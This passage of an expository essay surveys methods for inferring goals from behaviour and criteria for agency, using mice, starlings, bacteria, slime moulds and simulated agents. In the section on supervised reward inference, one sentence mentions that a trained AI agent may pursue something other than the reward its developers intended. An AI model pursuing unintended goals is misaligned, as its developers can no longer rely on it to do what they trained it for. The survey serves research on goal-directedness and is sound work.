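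A correlation of 0.3 means that one quantity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. This is modest, but the rewards were inferred from behaviour alone and could have been unrelated to dopamine. The inferred rewards were also distributed in roughly the same way as the dopamine signals. That is less impressive, since the researchers had chosen a lopsided distribution for the rewards because dopamine signals are lopsided. Dopamine is also an imperfect standard. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite evidence that it reflects the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, so a correctly inferred reward need not match it.

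The assumption about risk affects what the method can infer about rewards. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues trained an agent that usually avoided a goal with an unpredictable reward. Their method correctly recovered both the average and the variability of that reward. An observer who assumed that the agent ignored risk would have had to explain the same behaviour by a lower average reward.

A mouse may also want different things at different times. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) studied a thirsty mouse in a branching maze with a water spout at one of its 64 dead ends and a home cage at the entrance. They used an existing method to divide its journeys into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration, then inferred a separate reward function for each. They assumed that the mouse chose by softmax, usually taking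 the better path but sometimes a worse one.

The inferred rewards were highest near the water in the first case and near home in the second. Nobody knows the true rewards, so the researchers compared their results with rewards another method had inferred. Both sets had a correlation of about 0.4 with an idealised map in which only the water or only the cage mattered or, for exploration, every place mattered equally. The two methods may share assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the inferred rewards are correct. In a simulated grid where the true rewards were known, the inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.96 with them, but the simulated agents did have the kind of goals the method is designed to infer.

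During exploration, the mouse seemed to find places near the water less rewarding. This may be partly an artefact, because journeys that went directly to the water had already been classified as water-seeking. Letting goals change also makes it easier to explain away mistakes. Whether a wrong turn on the way to the water counts as an error or as the start of exploration depends on how the observer divides up the journeys.

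Wang and colleagues also modelled freely moving mice, with tendencies such as turning and grooming that grew stronger or weaker from moment to moment. They tested whether the model could recognise behaviour that people had labelled and tell real movements from mismatched ones, and it did better than three other methods. They did not infer rewards for these mice, so the result is evidence that the model describes how the mice move, but not that it captures what they want.

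### Learning from agents that choose badly

Some recent methods no longer assume that the agent chooses well. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on behaviour for which the reward is already known. The network learns to infer the reward directly from behaviour, so nobody has to describe the planner. They tested this on simulated robot arms, mostly with 1,280 training tasks and 100 examples of behaviour for each.

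In one test, an arm was supposed to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the examples only showed it reaching towards the target. A new robot trained on the inferred reward brought the object 82% of the way to the target on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the examples made no progress. The network also worked for arms that always reached for a point on the opposite side from the target, like the minimiser in the maze. If many animals with known goals always did the opposite of what would achieve them, an observer could learn to infer the next animal's goal by reading its behaviour in reverse.

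Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a suitable network, their method does as well on average as any method could with the behaviour available. The proof requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples. This condition is hard to meet for animals, because a mouse looking for water in a laboratory may plan differently from one avoiding owls in a field. Artificial agents with known reward functions are easier to create in large numbers, but a trained agent may pursue something other than the reward its developers used, and then the examples have the wrong labels.

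In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use several imperfect agents that share a goal. Someone has to state an upper limit on how much reward each agent loses compared with perfect behaviour. The method then keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits.

Suppose the left arm of a maze has reward L and the right arm has reward 1 − L. One animal turns left 90% of the time and loses at most 0.05 per trial compared with always choosing the better arm, so L must be between 0.47 and 0.75. Another animal turns left 40% of the time and loses at most 0.1, so L must be between 0.38 and 0.58. Only values from 0.47 to 0.58 fit both animals, although neither chooses perfectly. Kim and colleagues proved that with enough variety among the agents, and limits close to their actual losses, the method can find the right set of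 reward functions even if none of the agents is nearly perfect.

The range still includes 0.5, the value at which both arms are worth the same. Neither choice would then be a mistake, so an agent with no preferences would be consistent with any record of choices. Kim and colleagues add further requirements to exclude such reward functions, because behaviour alone can't rule them out.

The stated limits on loss replace the planner that other methods assume. If the animal that always turns left loses nothing, L must be at least 0.5. If it may lose up to 0.4, L can be as low as 0.3, and if it may lose up to 1, L can be anything. For people, other information about their skill may suggest a reasonable limit, but it is hard to say how much an animal is losing without first saying what it wants. The starlings that chose the informative key, for example, lost a great deal if they wanted food but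 nothing if they wanted early information.

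## Whether something can be an agent without maximising utility

Any fixed behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one that fits can't tell us whether something is an agent. This is called the *triviality problem*. A rock, for example, maximises a utility function that is 1 for lying still and 0 for anything else. Methods that infer a goal from behaviour assume that there is a goal to infer, so they would work just as well on the rock. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with a creature that just twitches on the ground.

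We can rule out such utility functions by fixing the list of options beforehand, but then the test may be too strict. No fixed ranking of foods fits the slime moulds whose choice between two foods changed when a third became available. Yet a slime mould that searches for food and avoids harmful light seems more like an agent than a rock does. A useful account of agency has to exclude rocks without requiring perfect consistency, and the main accounts differ in how much deviation they allow.

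### Every fixed behaviour is the best way to achieve something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) formalised the triviality problem as a theorem in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine an observer who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs and attributes to it a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. The goal is to make some event happen at least once, and the beliefs may be false. An interpretation is acceptable if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of achieving the goal if the attributed beliefs were true.

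Every system has an acceptable interpretation, though it may be trivial. If a system is interpreted as believing that success is impossible, for example, all its possible actions are equally good. McGregor and colleagues therefore also looked for interpretations in which the system's actual behaviour is the only best one. They proved that every deterministic behaviour has such an interpretation. The rock, for example, can be interpreted as believing that it will lose all chance of success if it ever does anything but lie still. Random behaviour has no such interpretation, because if tossing a coin to choose between left and right is a best policy, always going left must be just as good. A starling that takes worms on a random 80% of occasions therefore fails this stricter test, even though the rock passes it.

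The result changes if the system's abilities are limited. Suppose an insect with no memory flies along a hedge that has two identical gaps. It finds nothing if it turns in at the first gap, 4 units of food if it turns in at the second, and 1 unit if it passes both. An insect that always turns in gets 0, and one that never does gets 1. If it passes each gap with probability 2/3, it turns in at the second gap 2/9 of the time and passes both 4/9 of the time, so it averages 4 × 2/9 + 1 × 4/9 = 1.33 units. This random behaviour therefore yields more food on average than either fixed rule.

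McGregor and colleagues use one such problem, the absent-minded driver, to show that random behaviour can be uniquely best for an agent with limited memory. They suspect that accounting for such limits will help separate useful interpretations from silly ones, but they have only begun to work out how.

### A bacterium and a bubble

*E. coli* is a harder case than a rock. Rotating its hair-like flagella one way drives this bacterium forward, and rotating them the other way makes it tumble and face a new direction. *Decision Making in Plants* (Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2023) describes how it repeatedly measures the concentration of a chemical, using a signalling system that serves as a simple memory. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it gradually moves towards the food.

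In a discussion of his essay *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), John Wentworth said he wanted to know in what sense *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximiser and a rock doesn't. He noted that some choices of utility function and beliefs would make the claim about the bacterium trivial. To avoid this, he proposed deriving both from the trade-offs a system accepts, as analysts infer the market's probabilities for future share prices from the prices of stock options.

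We might test whether bacteria maximise utility by measuring their exchange rates between foods. Suppose the bacteria divide evenly between 2 units of one sugar and 1 unit of an amino acid, and also between 1 unit of the amino acid and 3 units of another sugar. If they have a fixed scale of value, they should also divide evenly between 2 units of the first sugar and 3 units of the second. This prediction could be wrong, so the claim that they maximise utility would no longer be trivial.

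Consistent trade-offs may not be enough to make something an agent, because simple physics can produce them. A bubble rising through boiling water follows an irregular path in a consistent direction, like a bacterium moving towards sugar, and may grow and divide on the way. It may even have stable exchange rates, because when a current pushes it sideways while its buoyancy pushes it up, the two forces add together much as the values of two goods do.

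*The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that moves from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end points, even if something disturbs it. A pot of water with a bubble in it seems to qualify, because the bubble reaches the surface from almost anywhere in the pot, even if someone stirs the water.

We can exclude the bubble only by considering how it moves. The bacterium compares a measurement with an earlier one and changes its behaviour according to the result. The bubble measures nothing, and the forces on it at each moment are enough to explain where it goes. But a definition based on measurement alone would make thermostats agents, because they also take measurements and act on them.

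### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's material. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

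Dennett replies to the triviality problem that anyone may take the intentional stance towards a rock, but it is useless. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of his examples in *Agents and Devices*. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the intentional stance is much simpler. Even the part that picks moves without looking ahead would take a huge list of numbers to describe mechanically, but we can predict a lot about it by assuming that it wants to win.

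On Dennett's view, something that makes mistakes is still an agent as long as we predict it better by assuming it has a goal than by other means. But this leaves open how much better the predictions have to be. Which way of predicting it is most useful also depends on what the observer knows and can calculate.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues made the comparison mathematical. They describe a *device* by how it responds to each input, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. Since any system fits both kinds of description, they ask which kind makes its behaviour more probable. If the observer initially considers both equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

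P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour if agent) / [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)]

In a made-up example, a mouse turns left or right at ten forks. It smells food on the left at five and on the right at the other five. The mouse can be described as an agent that wants food but turns the wrong way at some unknown rate. It can also be described as a device that has one tendency to turn left when the smell is on the left, and a separate tendency to turn left when the smell is on the right.

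An agent with error rate ε makes ten correct turns with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰. If we treat every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, this probability averages 1/11. For the device, we average over two unknown tendencies, which gives 1/6 for each side and 1/36 for both.

| Turns towards food: smell on left, smell on right | Probability if agent | Probability if device | Probability that the mouse is an agent |
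|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5, 5 of 5 | 0.091 | 0.028 | 77% |
| 4 of 5, 4 of 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 | 65% |
| 5 of 5, 3 of 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0028 | 42% |
| 5 of 5, 0 of 5 | 0.0004 | 0.028 | 1% |

The agent description fits well when the mouse makes no mistakes, because one goal explains its turns in both directions. Two mistakes weaken the fit only a little if there is one on each side, but they count against the description if both are on the same side. So the pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. The mouse in the last row always turns left, and a device description fits it far better.

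Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four balloons. Their agent description allowed four goals, one for each balloon, and occasional mistakes. Their device description based the chance of each move on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was more than 250 million times as probable as the agent description. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description.

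The method can also identify something as an agent when it makes large mistakes. In one test, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, yet the agent description was almost 100,000 times as probable as the device description, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple device would have been unlikely to get there at all. When the triangle moved at random, neither description predicted its moves well, and the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device.

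In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description was far more probable when Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same goal, but the agent description was far more probable when they allowed an agent to change its goal occasionally. Whether the triangle is classified as an agent therefore depends on which deviations the observer has allowed for in advance.

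This method avoids the triviality problem by limiting the possible goals or giving complicated ones a lower initial probability. In the most general version, each extra bit in the description of a utility function halves its initial probability. The twitching creature's utility function would have to list every twitch, so describing the creature as an agent would have no advantage over describing it as a device.

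If the list of devices includes every possible computer program, the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found returns, because the description of an agent as a device can be only slightly longer than its description as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which reduces the problem.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, takes a stricter approach than comparing predictions. It examines whether changes in a system's internal state are consistent with updating beliefs about things it can't see, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. This approach allows no mistakes relative to the attributed beliefs and goal, but Biehl and Virgo don't argue that all agents are rational.

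### How much a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into two categories. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Suppose getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The calculation has four steps:

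1. For each possible success rate, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. With a single choice, the result is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(αU).
2. Choose the α that best predicts the mouse. Here that is the α at which softmax succeeds 80% of the time, so e^(2α) = 0.8/0.2 = 4 and α is about 0.69.
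3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this rule gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the same average for a coin toss, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness towards cheese |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
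| 0% | 0.69 |

The score falls gradually as the mouse makes more mistakes, so there is no point at which it stops being an agent. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always goes towards it, because α can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because systematic avoidance is unlikely to be an accident, but note that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

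The scores for successive choices add up. Over 100 choices, the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores about 19, so its behaviour is roughly 200 million times as probable if it has the goal as it would be by chance. The behaviour of a mouse that often makes mistakes can therefore still be very strong evidence that it has a goal.

If a utility function could depend on an agent's actions, any deterministic behaviour would get the highest possible score. To avoid this triviality problem, the observer chooses which features of the world the utility function can depend on, and leaves out the actions themselves. Suppose a mouse always turns left, and the cheese is on the left only half the time. The mouse scores 0 if the utility function depends on whether it gets the cheese, but 0.69 if the function depends on which end of the corridor it reaches. An observer who chooses the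 wrong features may miss a real goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents crossing a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. The scores fell towards zero as the researchers made the agents act more randomly. They also fell when the target area grew from one square to four, even though the agents still behaved optimally. Reaching an easy target provides less evidence, because many behaviours would reach it by chance. The score stayed high when the researchers instead searched for the best-fitting utility function. The agents always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching just those squares fitted their behaviour well.

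*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares how likely a behaviour would be if a goal were chosen at random and pursued nearly optimally with how likely it would be if the behaviour itself were chosen at random. In the paper's small test worlds, the best clue was whether the simulated agent stayed where it was. Behaviour that was optimal for some goal involved staying put less often than random behaviour did. A rock stays put, so it would not look goal-directed by that clue, even though it perfectly maximises some utility function.

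### Agents that have to be good enough

The accounts based on prediction don't set a minimum level of success. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do set one. They define a *bounded goal-conditioned agent* as a system that someone can give a goal, and that then succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would:

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible P(success))

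Here δ is the largest allowed failure rate relative to the best agent. The condition must hold for every goal up to a certain *depth*, which is the number of subgoals the agent has to achieve in sequence.

Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Suppose the repair has three steps that each work 90% of the time, so the whole repair works 73% of the time. The robot can find an engineer 80% of the time, but it has no time to try both plans. If δ is 0.1, the robot must succeed at least 72% of the time, so it still qualifies if it always attempts the repair, the worse plan. If δ is 0.05, it must succeed at least 76% of the time, so it has to look for the engineer. If the maximum depth is 2, this goal doesn't count, because the repair alone has three subgoals.

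Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent satisfies the axioms of rational choice, and they note that current AI agents don't. Their definition even allows cyclic choices if the options' success rates are close enough. Suppose three plans succeed 80%, 78% and 76% of the time, and δ is 0.1. Whichever two are available, the success rate the robot must reach is 72% or lower, so it can choose either. It could choose the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. The definition also doesn't specify which goals the robot would prefer if nobody gave it one.

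The requirement is still demanding. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent must have learned a model of its surroundings, in the sense that an observer could work out from its choices how likely each action is to have each result. If an action has a result with probability P, and the agent can handle goals of depth n, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

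For an outcome that happens half the time, the choices of an agent with δ = 0.2 and a maximum depth of 51 would reveal the outcome's probability to within about 0.11. The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Because the agent does nearly as well as possible, its choice is evidence about which way is more likely to work.

The proof doesn't apply to agents that handle only goals of depth 1, which concern immediate results. Richens and colleagues showed that such an agent can perform perfectly without revealing anything useful about these probabilities. An agent can therefore violate the axioms and still need an accurate picture of the world, but only if it has to achieve a wide range of goals that take several steps.

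### Whether agency depends on the observer

All these methods require the observer to choose something, such as a list of goals, the features that matter or an acceptable failure rate. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition with four conditions, and argue that each depends on a choice the observer makes:

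- *An agent has a boundary.* If a person feels their way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- *It is the source of its own actions.* A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this condition and a wall falling to a wrecking ball doesn't, but formal methods for finding the source of an action give different answers depending on which variables the observer includes.
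- *It has a goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C might have the goal of setting it to 20°C. To dismiss this goal as meaningless, we need a rule about which goals are meaningful.
- *It adapts to its surroundings.* An animal that always responds to a smell in the same way is adaptive if any change in its behaviour counts, but not if only a change in the way it responds counts.

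*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by criticising MacDermott's measure. In one of its examples, a mouse looks for cheese where there is none. In another, a black hole takes the place of the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. We can't distinguish a mouse with a goal from one that moves at random in either case.

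These examples do little to undermine the measure, which gives a score of 0 if the mouse can't affect the outcome. A score of 0 means that the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. The mouse may still want cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues warn against treating a lack of evidence as a lack of goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow or just a full stomach. An experimenter can rule out some of these by offering bread or a yellow block, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. They also point out that other agents complicate the measure. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out as the number of possible choices grows.

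Looking inside the mouse may not settle what its goal is either. Rajcic and Søgaard cite recordings by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues in which mouse nerve cells tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task. They conclude that an animal can reach a goal reliably without representing it. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second program could not identify from a network's raw connection strengths which task it had learned. This is weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system, because two networks can store the same solution in different places. Xu and Rivera had some success using recordings of activity in language models rather than connection strengths.

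*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it is no longer an objective feature of the system. It proposes that agency requires the highest of three levels of information processing. But a property can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the ground or to another train, yet there is a right answer once we have chosen. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame and no agreed principle for choosing one.

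### Agents that keep themselves alive

Many biologists and philosophers of biology look for a standard for judging actions that comes from the organism instead of the observer. An organism dies unless it keeps repairing itself and obtaining energy, so some actions are good or bad for it whatever anyone thinks. A thermostat, by contrast, does nothing to keep itself in existence, and its user sets its target temperature.

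Lee and colleagues apply an account of this kind, by William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich, to bacteria and plants. On this account, an organism makes a decision if it has mechanisms that measure conditions, evaluate them by what it needs to survive, and select one behaviour over another. It doesn't need a central controller. The medicinal leech, for example, chooses between swimming and crawling through the combined effect of 21 separate clusters of nerve cells. The account excludes many processes inside living things because they take no measurements.

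One example is pea plants whose roots could grow into two pots with the same average level of nutrients, one steady and one variable. The plants favoured the variable pot when the average was low, and the steady one when the average was high enough for their needs. Suppose a plant needs 5 units to survive. If the average is 4, a steady supply would kill it, but an even chance of 2 or 6 would give it a 50% chance of surviving. If the average is 8, a steady supply is safe, but an even chance of 4 or 12 would give it a 50% chance of dying. Maximising a utility function that is 1 at or above 5 units and 0 below would lead to the same choices, so in this case seeking survival is equivalent to maximising utility.

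The standards of utility and survival give different results in other cases. An animal whose cyclic preferences do it no harm in the wild can keep itself alive, so it meets the survival standard despite its inconsistency. The addict who consistently maximises drug intake does well by the utility standard but badly by the survival one. Biological accounts therefore allow any deviation from maximising utility that the organism can survive, at least in its normal surroundings.

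López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, support the general approach but think that earlier versions fail in one of two ways. Some versions treat agency as a basic property of life without saying what evidence would count against it. López-Díaz and Gershenson cite DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) for the objection that experiments can't falsify such claims. A defender can say that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is feeding itself and that one swimming away is avoiding some unknown danger. Other versions define agency as the ability to return to a stable state, which a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do to some extent.

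Their own proposal separates four conditions. A system is *autonomous* if it rebuilds the parts that keep it going, and *goal-directed* if it maintains the conditions it needs to survive. It is an *agent* if it also changes how it deals with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. It is *open-ended* if it can develop new ways of sensing, acting and surviving. A provisional list of measurable signs for these conditions makes the theory easier to test than its predecessors, but researchers still have to show that the signs distinguish agents from other systems.

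### What each account implies about the slime mould

On most of these accounts, the slime mould can be an agent despite its inconsistent choices. MacDermott's measure shows how much difference the inconsistency makes. Latty and Beekman's slime moulds split about 50–50 between two foods, and about 80–20 once a decoy was added. Suppose that none chose the decoy, and that these shares are the probabilities of a single slime mould choosing each food when it faces each menu once.

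If the value of a food can depend on the menu, the best prediction is a 50–50 split between the two main foods on the first menu and 80–20 on the second, which scores 0.60 in total. If each food must have a fixed value, the best prediction is 65–35 on both menus, which scores 0.50. So a fixed utility function achieves about five-sixths of the improvement over chance, although it can't explain the decoy effect. By this measure, the slime mould is clearly goal-directed towards some combination of food and darkness.

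Orseau and colleagues would have to compare that goal with a mechanical rule, such as "flow towards food and away from light". In a simple dish, the two descriptions are about equally short, so the slime mould may be a borderline case, like the thermostat. If it also found good routes through many different mazes, the agent description would be better, because one goal would explain behaviour that a mechanical description could only cover with a long list of responses.

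Richens and colleagues' definition doesn't fit the slime mould, because nobody can give the mould an arbitrary goal, such as reaching the light. The mould may still be an agent, since the definition was meant to describe systems that can achieve a wide range of goals, not to give a complete account of goal-directed behaviour.

Abel and colleagues would ask what the observer has chosen to count as the agent. We could treat a slime mould as one agent with inconsistent preferences or as many parts that each follow a simple rule. Rajcic and Søgaard would add that any score measures how well a particular model fits the slime mould, not a property of the slime mould itself.

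On Lee and colleagues' account, the slime mould seems to make decisions, because it detects food and light and, without a brain, responds to both in ways that usually help it survive. The decoy effect would count against this conclusion only if such choices regularly endangered the slime mould. López-Díaz and Gershenson would also want evidence of anticipation. An experimenter could test for this by repeatedly following a harmless signal with a bright light, then giving the signal alone to see whether the slime mould retreats.
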